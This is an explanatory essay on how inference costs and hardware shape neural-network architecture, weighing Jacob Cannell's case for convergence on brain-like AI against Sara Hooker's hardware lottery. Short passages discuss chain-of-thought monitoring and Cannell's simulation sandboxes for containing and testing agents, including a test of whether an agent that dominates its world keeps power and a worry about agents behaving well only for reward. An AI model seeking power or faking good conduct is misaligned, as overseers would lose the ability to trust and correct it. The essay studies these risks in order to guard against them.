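# Whether economic pressure pushes AI towards large neural networks, and whether safety can be built into the architecture

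## What an architecture is, and what it costs to run one

A neural network's architecture is the fixed plan that sets which operations the network performs, in what order, and where information can pass. Nearly all leading AI systems run on large neural networks, and their developers choose the architecture before training begins. That choice affects how capable the system becomes, what it costs to run, and how well people can understand and correct what it does.

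Writers on AI safety disagree about how freely developers can choose an architecture. Some argue that the cost of running AI will push every serious developer towards a large, roughly brain-like network, and that safety work must take this design as given. Others think that today's designs became dominant by circumstance, or that developers can still pick designs that are safer to build on. In this dispute, "brain-like" can loosely describe any large network that learns from data, which plainly includes today's language models. In its stricter sense, it describes a network that shares particular features of the brain, such as its recurrence (signals that loop back), its combination of memory and computation, or its learning and motivational systems.

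### Weights, layers and training

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another, in stages called layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a large table of numbers, the weights, and then applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing every negative value with zero. Without that rule, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. The architecture fixes how many layers there are, how big the tables are and how the layers connect. Training then sets the values in the tables.

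A language model starts training with random weights. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually follows, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts all the weights a little in the better direction. It repeats this over a great deal of text, about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 models according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). The developer then freezes the weights. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference. Two networks with the same architecture can behave very differently if they were trained on different data, so no architecture guarantees good behaviour by itself.

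### One token through a transformer

Most language models are transformers, a design built around an operation called attention. Llama 2-13B, an older Meta model, is small enough to follow in detail. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* gives its dimensions. It has 13 billion weights, 40 layers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Suppose it has processed all of a prompt except the last token. The model looks that token up in a table and retrieves a list of 5,120 numbers that represents it. The list then passes through the 40 layers, each of which has an attention part and a feed-forward part.

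Attention brings in information from earlier in the text. The layer uses the current list to compute three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query with the key of every token so far, which gives one score per token. A function called softmax converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and the layer averages the tokens' values in those proportions. The result is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. If the current token is "it", the noun that "it" refers to might get a high score. Llama 2-13B runs 40 such comparisons in parallel in every layer, each with its own weights.

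The feed-forward part works on the current position alone. It expands the list, applies a nonlinear rule and compresses it again. It holds most of the model's weights, 8.5 billion of the 13 billion, while attention holds 4.2 billion. Each part adds its result to the list and leaves the earlier contents in place.

After the last layer, a final table converts the list into a score for each of the 32,000 tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and uses it as the next input. A page of output takes several hundred of these rounds, and each round must wait for the previous one to finish.

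In this design a token draws only on earlier tokens, so the keys and values of old tokens never change. Operators save them in a store called the KV cache (for "key" and "value"), so each round computes only the new token's entries instead of processing the entire text again. The cache grows with the text. For one text of 8,192 tokens, Llama 2-13B needs 6.7 gigabytes of cache, while its weights take up 26 gigabytes at two bytes each. The caches for four users with texts of that length take up more memory than the weights.

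### Experts, recurrent layers and written reasoning

One modification of this basic plan, the mixture of experts, replaces the single feed-forward block in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights and 256 experts per layer, but uses only nine experts and 37 billion weights for each token, according to Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*. Newer models are larger and use a slightly smaller share of their weights per token. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them per token, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. Using only a few experts per token reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because all the experts must stay in memory in case the router picks them, as Patel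 and Singh point out.

A recurrent layer replaces the growing cache with a state of fixed size, which it updates at each token, so the thousandth token takes no more computation or memory than the tenth. However, the state can hold only a summary of the earlier tokens. Many recent models are hybrids, which combine ordinary attention layers with recurrent layers or with linear attention, a related method that needs less computation and memory. Hybrids can use much less memory than ordinary models. Raschka lists an ordinary 33-billion-weight model whose cache grows by 208 kibibytes per token, and a 120-billion-weight hybrid from the chip company Nvidia whose cache grows by 8. For a text of 524,288 tokens, the ordinary model's cache would take up roughly 110 gigabytes and the hybrid's about 4.

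Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers. It needs no new kind of layer. Each written token goes back in as input, so the model can build on its earlier steps and carry a calculation further than one pass through its layers would allow. The written steps also leave a record that people can read. Researchers call the longest stretch of computation between two readable points the system's opaque serial depth. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, observe that long runs of thought tokens delay the answer and strain memory.

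### Why memory traffic limits the speed

Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, also argue that the cost of inference decides whether AI is economically viable. Most of that cost has a simple physical cause, which can be seen in a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) with 32 billion weights of one byte each. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 64 billion operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second finishes them in 64 microseconds.

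The weights, however, do not fit in the small memory on the processor, so it has to read them from separate memory chips for each new token. If it reads 10^12 bytes a second, 32 billion bytes take 32 milliseconds, 500 times as long as the arithmetic. A single user would get about 31 tokens a second, and the processor would be busy 0.2% of the time. Moving data also takes far more energy than computing with it. Patel and Singh put one 64-bit read from off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules and one arithmetic operation on the chip at a few picojoules.

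Operators get around this by serving many requests together. Once a block of weights has arrived, the processor can apply it to hundreds of users' tokens before fetching the next block. With 500 requests processed together, the arithmetic also takes 32 milliseconds, and the same chip produces over 15,000 tokens a second if we ignore the caches. Reading a prompt also moves less data per token, because the model has all the prompt's tokens at the start and can process them in parallel, reusing each weight across them. For Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that generation moves roughly 100 times as much data per operation as reading the prompt does.

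The chip figures in this example are round numbers from Cannell's 2022 essay *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, which uses the bottleneck to argue that efficient AI will come to resemble the brain. Current chips do arithmetic and read memory much faster. For one Rubin processor, its newest, Nvidia specifies 17.5 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second and a memory bandwidth of 19.2 × 10^12 bytes a second. (Nvidia lowered its bandwidth targets in the autumn of 2026, as Amir reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026), so older comparisons may show a higher figure.) On that chip, the example model needs about 3.7 microseconds of arithmetic and 1.7 milliseconds of reading per token, so reading still takes around 450 times as long.

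The imbalance has grown over the years. Ma and Patterson report that Nvidia's processors became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep widening. In January 2026 they also wrote that nobody had yet designed a mainstream AI processor solely for language-model inference. Google announced something close to one that April, the TPU 8i. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* lists its speed as 10.1 × 10^15 four-bit operations a second and its memory bandwidth as 8.6 × 10^12 bytes a second. Even with the example's weights stored in half a byte each, reading them would take this chip nearly 300 times as long as the arithmetic.

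Splitting a model across several chips shortens the wait, because each chip reads only its share of the model. But the chips must exchange results within every layer, and each exchange adds a fixed delay, however short the message. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* identifies this delay as a critical bottleneck when operators want fast output. It also finds that speculative decoding, in which a model checks several guessed tokens in a single pass, can double the speed at no extra cost. This works because the processor has spare arithmetic capacity.

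The KV cache limits how many users a chip can serve at once. Users share the weights, but each has a separate cache, and the chip must read that whole cache for every token the user receives. How To Scale Your Model calculates the effect for Llama 2-13B on eight of Google's older TPU v5e chips, with 8,192 tokens of text per user, and then repeats the calculation for a cache one fifth the size.

| Requests at once | Time per round, full cache | Tokens per second, full cache | Time per round, small cache | Tokens per second, small cache |
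|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 ms | 201 | 4 ms | 240 |
| 16 | 20 ms | 788 | 7 ms | 2,212 |
| 64 | 69 ms | 923 | 17 ms | 3,757 |
| 240 | 249 ms | 964 | 53 ms | 4,529 |

These are theoretical best cases, and some of them would not fit in memory. With the full cache, the eight chips run out of memory at about 16 requests, while the small cache leaves room for 64. In practice, the same hardware produces about 790 tokens a second with the full cache and about 3,760 with the small one. The small cache comes from grouped-query attention, a change to the architecture in which several of the side-by-side comparisons share one set of keys and values. Meta adopted it in later Llama models. Patel and Singh reasonably regard such changes as decisions about memory bandwidth more than about modelling, so running costs already influence the details of the design.

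### Where safety can act

Developers can build safety measures into the network's architecture, build them into the wider system around the network, or add them after the design is fixed. In the architecture, a developer might reject any network that carries long reasoning in its internal numbers, so that such reasoning has to pass through text. The wider system is the ordinary software that gives a network its tools, stored files and permissions, and connects it to other networks. A developer might build in a rule there that a person must approve each payment before it goes out. Once the design is fixed, developers can still train the model further to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor its behaviour.

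An architecture-level constraint is a requirement that rules out some network or system designs before training. Layered safety means measures that developers add to a design they chose for other reasons. In practice the two depend on each other. For example, a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought is an added layer, but it can only catch reasoning that the model writes out, which depends on the architecture.

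Any of these measures may carry an alignment tax, which EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines as the extra money, delay or lost performance involved in making an AI system aligned rather than unaligned. "Aligned" means roughly that the system pursues what people intend. markovial and Dakara write that if there were no tax, nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the maximum tax, an aligned system would be useless, so the only choices would be to deploy an unaligned system or none. They expect the actual tax to fall somewhere in between.

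Memory traffic is one way to estimate the tax. Suppose a safety requirement forced the operator of Llama 2-13B to keep the full-size cache. On the figures above, each chip would produce about a fifth as many tokens as it otherwise could, and a competitor who ignored the requirement could charge far less. A requirement that only added a little arithmetic might cost almost nothing at small batch sizes, because the processor is already idle while data loads from memory.

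According to the EA Forum, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes paying the alignment tax from reducing it. Paying it means persuading developers to accept it, or helping them coordinate so that nobody loses by accepting it. Reducing it can mean advancing algorithms that are already easier to align, or making existing algorithms easier to align. The disagreement over architecture is largely about which of these two ways of reducing the tax to pursue. People who want to build safety into the design favour the first, while people who expect one design to win regardless would rather work on that design.

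Whether designs will converge is therefore a different question from whether safety can shape them. Even if every developer ends up with a large network that learns from data, someone still has to decide how much of its reasoning passes through readable text, how much state it carries from token to token, and what the surrounding software allows it to do. If the safer options are cheap, developers could converge on a broad design and still make it safer. Designs might also stay varied while the safer ones remain too expensive for anyone to use. Whether safety can shape designs depends on the size of the alignment tax and on who is willing to pay it.

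## The case that efficiency leads to large, brain-like networks

Jacob Cannell, who was running a startup and writing about AI in his free time, set out the fullest case for convergence in 2022. He spread it over several long posts on the forum LessWrong and many replies to commenters. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Evolution made brains about as efficient as physics allows for a conventional computer of their size and power.
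2. Computer hardware is approaching the same limits. It moves from serial chips to parallel chips and then to neuromorphic chips, which store each weight where the computation happens. Each phase speeds up a narrower class of programs.
3. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, keeps arriving at mechanisms that the brain already uses.
4. Markets select AI systems for cost, much as evolution selected brains for energy use.
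5. Advanced AI will therefore be a large, brain-like network.

In the comments under *Brain Efficiency* (2022), the post that contains most of the physics, Cannell wrote that "economic pressure will naturally push the industry towards neuromorphic brain style AGI designs". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly everything the human brain does. He expected it to arrive in two stages. Early AGI would be a large learning network on GPUs (the parallel chips that run most AI today), which is brain-like in a loose sense. Later AGI would run on hardware that unites memory and computation, making it brain-like in a strict sense. Most objections to his argument weaken the second forecast more than the first.

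### How close the brain is to physical limits

Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 0.018 electronvolts (3 × 10^-21 joules) at room temperature. Cannell argues that a working computer needs much more, because a switch that uses so little energy gives the wrong result almost half the time. The error rate falls to about 1% at 0.1 electronvolts, and errors become extremely rare at 1 electronvolt. He therefore takes 1 electronvolt, about 50 times the Landauer limit, as the energy needed for a reliable bit.

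Cannell then applied the same reasoning to wires, which fill most of the volume of both brains and chips. He modelled a wire as a row of tiles, each about one nanometre long (roughly the wavelength of an electron), and assumed that moving a bit across each tile takes one electronvolt. That gives about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per bit per millimetre, or about 10 femtojoules with elaborate error correction. Wires on real chips use similar amounts. For the brain, the model implies a minimum of roughly 1 watt for reliable signalling, and he estimates another 0.1 to 1 watt for the synapses. The brain runs on about 10 watts, so he put it within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had put the gap at about a factor of a million.

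The wire figure also shows why Cannell thinks the brain's layout matters. Suppose a GPU simulates a brain-sized network whose weights sit in memory three centimetres away. Each step moves about 10^15 bits over that distance, which takes 3,000 joules. At 100 steps a second, the GPU would need 300 kilowatts just to fetch weights. The brain never moves its weights, because each synapse both stores a weight and applies it. It sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, which are about 10,000 times fewer. This comparison bears on architecture much more directly than the Landauer limit does, and it would hold even if the brain were nowhere near that limit.

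*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, published in April 2023 under the name DaemonicSigil, argued that Cannell had presented engineering difficulties as laws of nature. Representing a reliable bit may take a lot of energy, but a machine can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and only the Landauer minimum has to become heat. Cannell estimated that multiplying two eight-bit numbers takes about 6,000 electronvolts, assuming that the hardware uses analog signals, as synapses do. The thermodynamic minimum for a digital multiplication is below 0.32 electronvolts. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

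Cannell answered that he had meant only ordinary, irreversible computers, the kind that people know how to build. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, might never be practical at room temperature, he said, and almost nobody was working on them. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". The narrower wording is easier to defend, but it makes a weaker claim, because it describes an engineering limit rather than a thermodynamic one, and inventors get around engineering limits fairly often.

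Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was sympathetic to Cannell's ideas and had given a talk on them, then offered a prize for checking them. His announcement, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, called DaemonicSigil's post unconvincing because Cannell had excluded exotic computers from the start. More than a hundred comments followed. In July 2023, Gietelink Oldenziel named four winners, DaemonicSigil, Ege Erdil, Steven Byrnes and a commenter called spxtr, who received $150 each. Cannell paid part of the prize money.

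The dispute was largely about wires. In standard electronics, a wire on a chip has to be charged and discharged, which uses energy of ½CV², where C is the wire's capacitance and V the voltage. A commenter had calculated this for a typical wire at one volt as 70 femtojoules per millimetre, close to Cannell's figure. Cannell took the match as strong confirmation of his tiles. But the two accounts predict different energies at other voltages. Under the standard formula, a tenth of the voltage means a hundredth of the energy, and the Landauer limit has no special role. Cannell replied that thermal noise of around 17 millivolts stops designers from lowering the voltage very far.

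Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, rejected the tiles altogether. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces his reasoning. If the voltage at one end of a 100-micrometre wire is raised over a tenth of a nanosecond, signals travel so fast that the voltage rises along the entire wire at practically the same time. The wire therefore never holds a row of separate bits that each have to overwrite the next, so no energy is needed to erase a bit at every nanometre.

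Following a suggestion by Erdil, spxtr worked out a counterexample to Cannell's minimum of 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. If a one-watt signal at 5 gigahertz is sent down 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable, about 0.09 watts arrive and 0.91 watts turn into heat. By the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, the cable could carry about 160 billion bits a second. The loss is then around 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well over a hundred times below Cannell's figure. Such a cable is far too thick to use inside a chip, and Cannell had already said that thick wires could do better but would take up too much space. The example therefore disproves a universal minimum, but it doesn't show that anyone can build much better chip wiring.

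Gietelink Oldenziel ended up much more sceptical. He judged the tile model "likely invalid", though he called his own assessment a layman's and still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. His view seems about right. The brain is an impressively efficient computer by the standards of today's chips, but the claim that physics leaves little room for anything better did not hold up in the contest.

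A related argument about heat has a similar weakness. Cannell calculated that a brain with a tenth of the radius and the same power would reach over 1,100 kelvin, using a formula for objects that lose heat only by radiation. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that blood cools brains and that engineers can cool chips even with liquid nitrogen. Cannell replied that he had meant the formula only as a starting point and that a correction would hardly affect his conclusion. Wentworth also objected more broadly that the brain may be efficient under constraints that engineers don't face. The brain evolved to fit in a skull and run on scarce food, and data centres don't have these limits.

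### From serial chips to neuromorphic ones

Cannell's second step is a history of computer hardware. Until about 2006, smaller transistors made nearly every program run faster. Clock speeds then stalled, and chip makers used the extra transistors to add more units working in parallel. After that, only programs that perform many similar operations at once, such as neural networks, kept getting much faster.

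Parallel chips made the memory bottleneck much worse. In the serial era, a chip could fetch roughly one number for each operation. By 2022, a GPU could perform about 1,000 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte, and the ratio has hardly changed since. Neuromorphic chips would bring the ratio back to about one to one because they would not have to move the weights. Cannell expects them to be the only way to keep improving hardware once ordinary chips can't be made more energy-efficient, apart from quantum or reversible computing.

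The history supports part of Cannell's argument, since each phase favoured neural networks over other software more strongly than the last. But as he points out, a neuromorphic chip would restrict the choice of neural network less than a GPU does. It would run at full efficiency on a single input, so designers would no longer need to find many inputs to process together. Networks with loops or sparse connections, which suit GPUs badly, would become practical.

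Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* also describes an economic obstacle. Manufacturers keep memory and processors on separate chips because specialised memory chips store data much more cheaply. Neuromorphic hardware will take over only if its built-in storage costs less than those chips. In late 2026, the leading AI processors still read their weights from separate memory, so the third phase remains a forecast.

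### Deep learning and the brain

For the third step, Cannell lists parts of modern networks that have counterparts in the brain. The rule that replaces negative values with zero came from models of neurons. Normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a network within a workable range, resembles a common brain circuit. Layers that add their results to a running list resemble the repeated refinement he sees in the cortex. He compares attention to synapses that change strength quickly, acting as short-term memory. He also cites studies in which the internal activity of language models predicts recordings from human brains, evidence that needs separate treatment.

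Since evolution and engineering are very different searches, Cannell treats their agreement as a sign that both have found something close to the best solution. Byrnes considers this weak evidence, because two methods can be about equally good at a task while a third, undiscovered one is far better. His example is an image-processing method that needs much less work in total but has to do it in 1,000 consecutive steps. Evolution could not have used it, because neurons are too slow. The brain recognises an object in as little as a tenth of a second, which leaves time for only a dozen or so steps.

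Cannell replied that long serial calculations use hardware poorly because most of a chip sits idle while one part works. Byrnes then suggested combining a large parallel processor with a small, fast serial one. Today's AI agents already look a little like this. A neural network does most of the computation, but it can write and run an ordinary program when it needs exact arithmetic, which neither brains nor neural networks do efficiently.

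In October 2022 Cannell added an argument about size. He proposed that the ability of a brain or an artificial network depends mainly on the total computation used to train it, P = CT, where C is the number of operations per cycle and T the number of training cycles. He estimated P for 17 brains, brain regions and artificial networks. He put a honey bee's brain at 10^17 operations, AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, at 5 × 10^17, OpenAI's GPT-3 at 3 × 10^23, and a human brain, by the age of about 30, at 10^25. The ranking roughly matches most people's sense of how capable these systems are. Cannell then extended the trend in computing power and estimated a 75% chance of AGI by 2032.

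The list is short, he chose it himself, and comparing a bee with an image classifier requires judgement. Even so, it is reasonable evidence that capable networks will be large, though it is little evidence that they will be brain-like in any stricter sense. The formula is supposed to hold for any network design that is flexible and efficient enough, which suggests that many designs would work.

The transformer is also an awkward case for Cannell, who himself says it won because it suited GPUs. A recurrent network has to finish one step before it starts the next, which leaves a parallel chip mostly idle. A transformer in training processes a thousand or more steps of a text at once. Its designers gave up recurrence, one of the brain's most obvious features, to make this possible. Cost pressure on the hardware of the time therefore favoured the less brain-like design.

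Cannell regarded this as temporary. He argued that creative thought depends on long trains of ideas, each building on the last, and that AGI would almost certainly need a good deal of recurrence. Feeding a transformer's output back in as input would probably help, but he expected the delays to severely limit this approach. He therefore thought it unlikely that transformers "in current form" would scale to AGI.

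Whether that forecast has held up as of late 2026 depends on how much change the phrase allows. Developers have trained models to write long chains of thought, which is close to the feedback Cannell described, and many recent models include recurrent layers. To that extent, the form did change in the direction he expected. But attention is still central to the leading models, which now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Cannell was right that models needed some way to build on their own earlier steps, but he seems to have underestimated how far they could get by writing those steps down.

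### Whether energy costs decide the design

The fourth step compares markets with evolution, and critics asked whether the two select for the same thing. A commenter called Vaniver compared birds with aeroplanes. Birds fly a long way on very few calories, but jet fuel is cheap and passengers care about speed, so airlines have no reason to copy birds. Electricity is also cheap, and a data centre can always buy more of it.

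Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had already written an essay against arguments from the brain's efficiency, believed that energy made up less than 10% of the cost of computing and that most of the rest went on hardware and buildings. He argued that chip designers could therefore waste energy if doing so made their chips faster or cheaper to manufacture, and that they had no need to imitate the brain, which evolved to save energy. He compared energy efficiency to "cheese efficiency". An AI that ate a billion kilograms of cheese a second would not be viable, but nobody designs AI around its cheese consumption.

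Cannell's own estimates support this. In 2022 he estimated that 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network on about one megawatt. Power and cooling would cost about $2,000 a year per copy, or 10% of the roughly $20,000 it would cost to rent data-centre GPUs, electricity included. On the cheapest consumer GPUs, which he put at $5,000 a year, the share would be 40%. For leading hardware, the share still appears to be below 10%. A processor that draws 2 kilowatts, including cooling and its part of the server, uses about $1,400 of electricity a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. If it rents for $3 an hour, or about $26,000 a year, electricity is about 5% of the price. The share would reach 10% only if the rent fell to around $1.60 an hour.

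In reply, Cannell conceded that energy was probably not a tight constraint on the cost of early AGI. His main argument was about speed and memory. He said that storing a brain-sized network takes about 1,000 GPUs. Those GPUs can run about 1,000 copies at once, but only of the same mind and only at about human speed, and adding more GPUs gives more copies instead of faster ones. He argued that ordinary chips could not compete with a hypothetical neuromorphic system that, for the same price, ran 1,000 copies each of 1,000 different minds at 100 times human speed.

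This is a better argument than the one about energy, since memory traffic dominates the cost of running large networks. It has two gaps. Cannell assumes that the neuromorphic system would cost the same, but the price of its storage is in doubt. He also assumes that customers want many different minds, but AI companies currently sell millions of people access to the same model. GPUs handle this well because all the users share the same weights. Neuromorphic hardware would have a much stronger market if every copy of a model kept learning from its own experience and so needed its own weights.

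Byrnes made the simplest version of the energy objection in a comment on the prize announcement. He wrote that if an AI server matched a human brain but used 1,000 times as much power, its electricity would still cost well under his local minimum wage. A thousand times the brain's 10 watts is 10 kilowatts, which costs about a dollar an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. He therefore said in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that he thought Cannell was wrong about wires but did not see the question as directly important for the risk from AI.

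Cannell largely agreed, with two reservations. Efficiency matters far more for robots because they have to carry their power supply, and energy would eventually limit the total number of AI systems. He put the world's power production at under 5 terawatts, enough to run at most 250 million systems at 20 kilowatts each. He added that the supply of GPUs was a much tighter limit at the time. These replies leave a real but gradual incentive to save energy, and developers can respond with smaller models or better chips as well as with brain-like ones.

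### What Cannell concludes about safety

If efficiency determines the general design of AI, developers cannot make it safe by choosing a different design. Cannell thinks the basic drive of intelligent systems is largely determined too, because any system that learns to act in a complicated world has to start by seeking what he calls empowerment, roughly the ability to influence what happens and keep many options open. The main remaining way to reduce the risk is then "control over the information environment", meaning control over what the system experiences while it learns.

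Empowerment alone is a dangerous goal, since an agent that only wants more influence has no reason to care about anyone else. Cannell proposes copying what he believes evolution did with humans. The agent begins with selfish curiosity and ambition, which drive it to learn. To predict other agents, it has to learn what they want. Developers then connect these predictions to the agent's own motivation, so that by the end of its development it tries to empower others.

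The hard part is finding the right connection, because nobody knows in advance which of the network's billions of artificial neurons will come to represent other agents' wishes. Cannell thinks the brain solves this with crude inborn detectors. A newly hatched bird, for example, has a rough template for "mother" and attaches itself to whatever it sees early on that fits. Similarly, an inborn circuit can connect to a learned one that tends to be active at the same moments. AI developers could find the relevant circuit in an earlier agent and build a trimmed copy of it into the next.

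They would test the results in simulation sandboxes, or "simboxes". Agents would grow up in worlds with no advanced technology and no concept of a computer, where magic stands in for dangerous inventions. Scores and observations would leave the simulation, but almost nothing would enter it. In the most demanding test, the agent that comes to dominate its world would have to choose between keeping permanent power and giving up its life to bring the others back. Cannell also worries about the agents' religions, because an agent that expects a god to judge it might behave well only for the reward.

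This plan leaves more room for architecture than Cannell's premises suggest. Developers would choose the inborn detectors, and the wiring from the model of others to the agent's own goals, before training. Cannell describes simboxes as a way to compare agent architectures for both intelligence and altruism. So he regards the large learning network as settled, while the motivational system attached to it remains open. Byrnes also sees much of the brain as a general learning system, but in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* he explains why he believes its inborn drives are more complicated than Cannell allows. If so, the motivational system would be harder to get right.

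In his review *LOVE in a simbox* (2022), Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs about AI, said his biggest concern was the plan's computing cost, which he doubted anyone could afford. A simulated village might be enough to reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but developers would need a much larger society to learn how an agent treats outsiders. Evolution may have taken half a billion years to produce the genetic nudges that make people altruistic, so reproducing them by trial and error could take a huge number of simulations. Cannell had proposed to save computer memory by letting the agents share most of their skills and memories, but McCluskey pointed out that this conflicts with the need to test many different sets of instincts.

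McCluskey saw "a fair amount of promise" in the approach and was fairly confident that researchers could keep an AI inside a simbox if they made that their top priority. He still expected the approach to fail by default, either because its cost would make it uncompetitive or because developers would release their systems after too little testing.

Cannell insisted that nobody should give an untested AGI access to humanity's accumulated knowledge, but developers have since trained language models on trillions of words of it, including plenty about computers, simulations and safety tests. Text is abundant and cheap, while a convincing simulated society would be expensive to build and run. The pressure to cut costs, which Cannell expects to determine the architecture, therefore discourages the kind of training he wants to use to make it safe.

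## The case that today's designs won by circumstance

Cannell infers that when many developers settle on the same design, it is probably close to the best one. They might also settle on the same design because they all work with the same tools. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, developed this explanation in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). Hooker says an idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

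### How neural networks won the lottery

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Backpropagation, the calculation used in training to work out how to adjust each weight, dates from 1963, and researchers reinvented it twice. By 1989 they had used it to train convolutional networks, the kind that later transformed image recognition. Deep networks were not widely accepted until decades later.

Hooker attributes much of the delay to the processors of the time. They handled long, varied lists of instructions well, but a neural network mostly repeats one simple operation an enormous number of times, and the narrow channel to memory slowed this down. Several groups built special AI computers in the 1980s and 1990s, but most suited LISP and Prolog, the programming languages of rule-based AI. A few teams made chips for neural networks, but without a mass market they could not afford to keep improving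 them.

Researchers finally found hardware that worked in the 2000s, when they discovered that they could train neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs), which were developed for video games. Hooker compares a 2012 Google project, which used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, with a paper published a year later, in which researchers solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

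An advocate of convergence can argue that this history supports their view, since the better idea did win once a suitable chip existed. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different machines. Still, her history shows that a field can overlook a good design for decades, so the absence of a successful rival today is weaker evidence for convergence than it seems.

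### The transformer and the graphics processor

Hooker wrote about deep networks in general, but her argument extends easily to the transformer, which even Cannell says won because it suited GPUs. GPUs were cheap and plentiful in the 2010s because of demand for video games. If the cheap, plentiful chip had instead been one that ran long sequences of small steps quickly, recurrent networks would have lost much less ground.

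Hooker's example of a design that may have lost out by circumstance is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to better handle rotated objects and the way parts form a whole. It relies on unusual operations that ordinary processors handle reasonably well but GPUs and Google's TPUs run very slowly. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests a more recent example, text diffusion, in which a model starts with a scrambled or blanked-out passage and refines all of it over several steps. This example is less convincing because most text-diffusion models use a transformer for the refining, so they change the order in which text appears more than they change the network.

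Investment then strengthens the winning design. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. She notes that it pays off only if people use it for more than three years, so chip designers aim at the models that already sell. Programmers also write fast software for the leading design, and people who try other designs have to do without it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware, by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available and so creating a market for them. But it adds that a field's prevailing ideas shape its new tools. Those tools are therefore likely to favour the leading design too.

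The best reply to Hooker is that researchers can compare designs regardless of how fast they run. They can train small versions of each, count the weights, data and arithmetic used, and measure how quickly the errors fall. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) compared transformers this way with LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks of the time. For networks of the same size, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text about as well as the transformers did, but they fell behind on later tokens because they made poorer use of what came before. GPU speed can't explain that gap. Such trials cost little compared with what large companies spend on running their models, and researchers have had years of funding to improve the alternatives.

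Small trials don't remove the bias completely. Researchers have spent years tuning training methods for transformers, so a new design is compared with one that has already been refined. A design that runs very poorly on GPUs may also be too slow to test properly, even at a small size.

Hooker's other argument, that bigger networks were bringing smaller returns, has held up less well. She cited an image classifier that scored 80%, while one nearly half its size scored 78.8%, and she doubted that developers could keep scaling up. Language models have since become vastly larger and far more capable. The hardware lottery therefore explains well why attention displaced recurrence when it did, but it explains less well why developers prefer large networks that learn from data, because that preference has survived several changes of hardware and design.

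### Chips that run only one design

Entrenchment is most extreme when a chip can run only the winning design. In June 2024 the Californian start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip that runs transformers but cannot run recurrent or convolutional networks. The company argued that this was an advantage, because only about 3% of the transistors on Nvidia's H100 do matrix multiplication, and a chip that gives up flexibility can use far more of its transistors for that. It claimed that a server with eight Sohu chips would produce over 500,000 tokens a second from a 70-billion-weight Llama model and replace 160 H100s.

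Etched cited the hardware lottery with approval and called chips like Sohu "the point of no return". If such a chip ran transformers ten times more cheaply than a GPU, a new design that could run only on GPUs would have to do the same job with less than a tenth of the computation to be cheaper. The company also admitted that its chips would be useless if another architecture replaced the transformer.

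Two years later Etched's position had changed. According to its press release of 30 June 2026, the company had a working chip, had raised $800 million and had signed customer contracts worth over $1 billion. The release did not mention Sohu. It listed Mamba, a recurrent design, among the models already running, and in it Etched promised support for "models of all shapes". Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) attributes the new system's performance mainly to running the arithmetic circuits at less than half the usual voltage and to faster memory sharing between chips. Both would help many kinds of neural network.

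There is little outside evidence of the gains. eWeek's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* (2026) noted that Etched had published no third-party benchmarks. Etched's *From Zero to One* (2026) reported that the company shipped its first rack in August to the trading firm Jane Street, which said it was pleased with early tests. Jane Street also led the latest funding round, which valued Etched at $21 billion.

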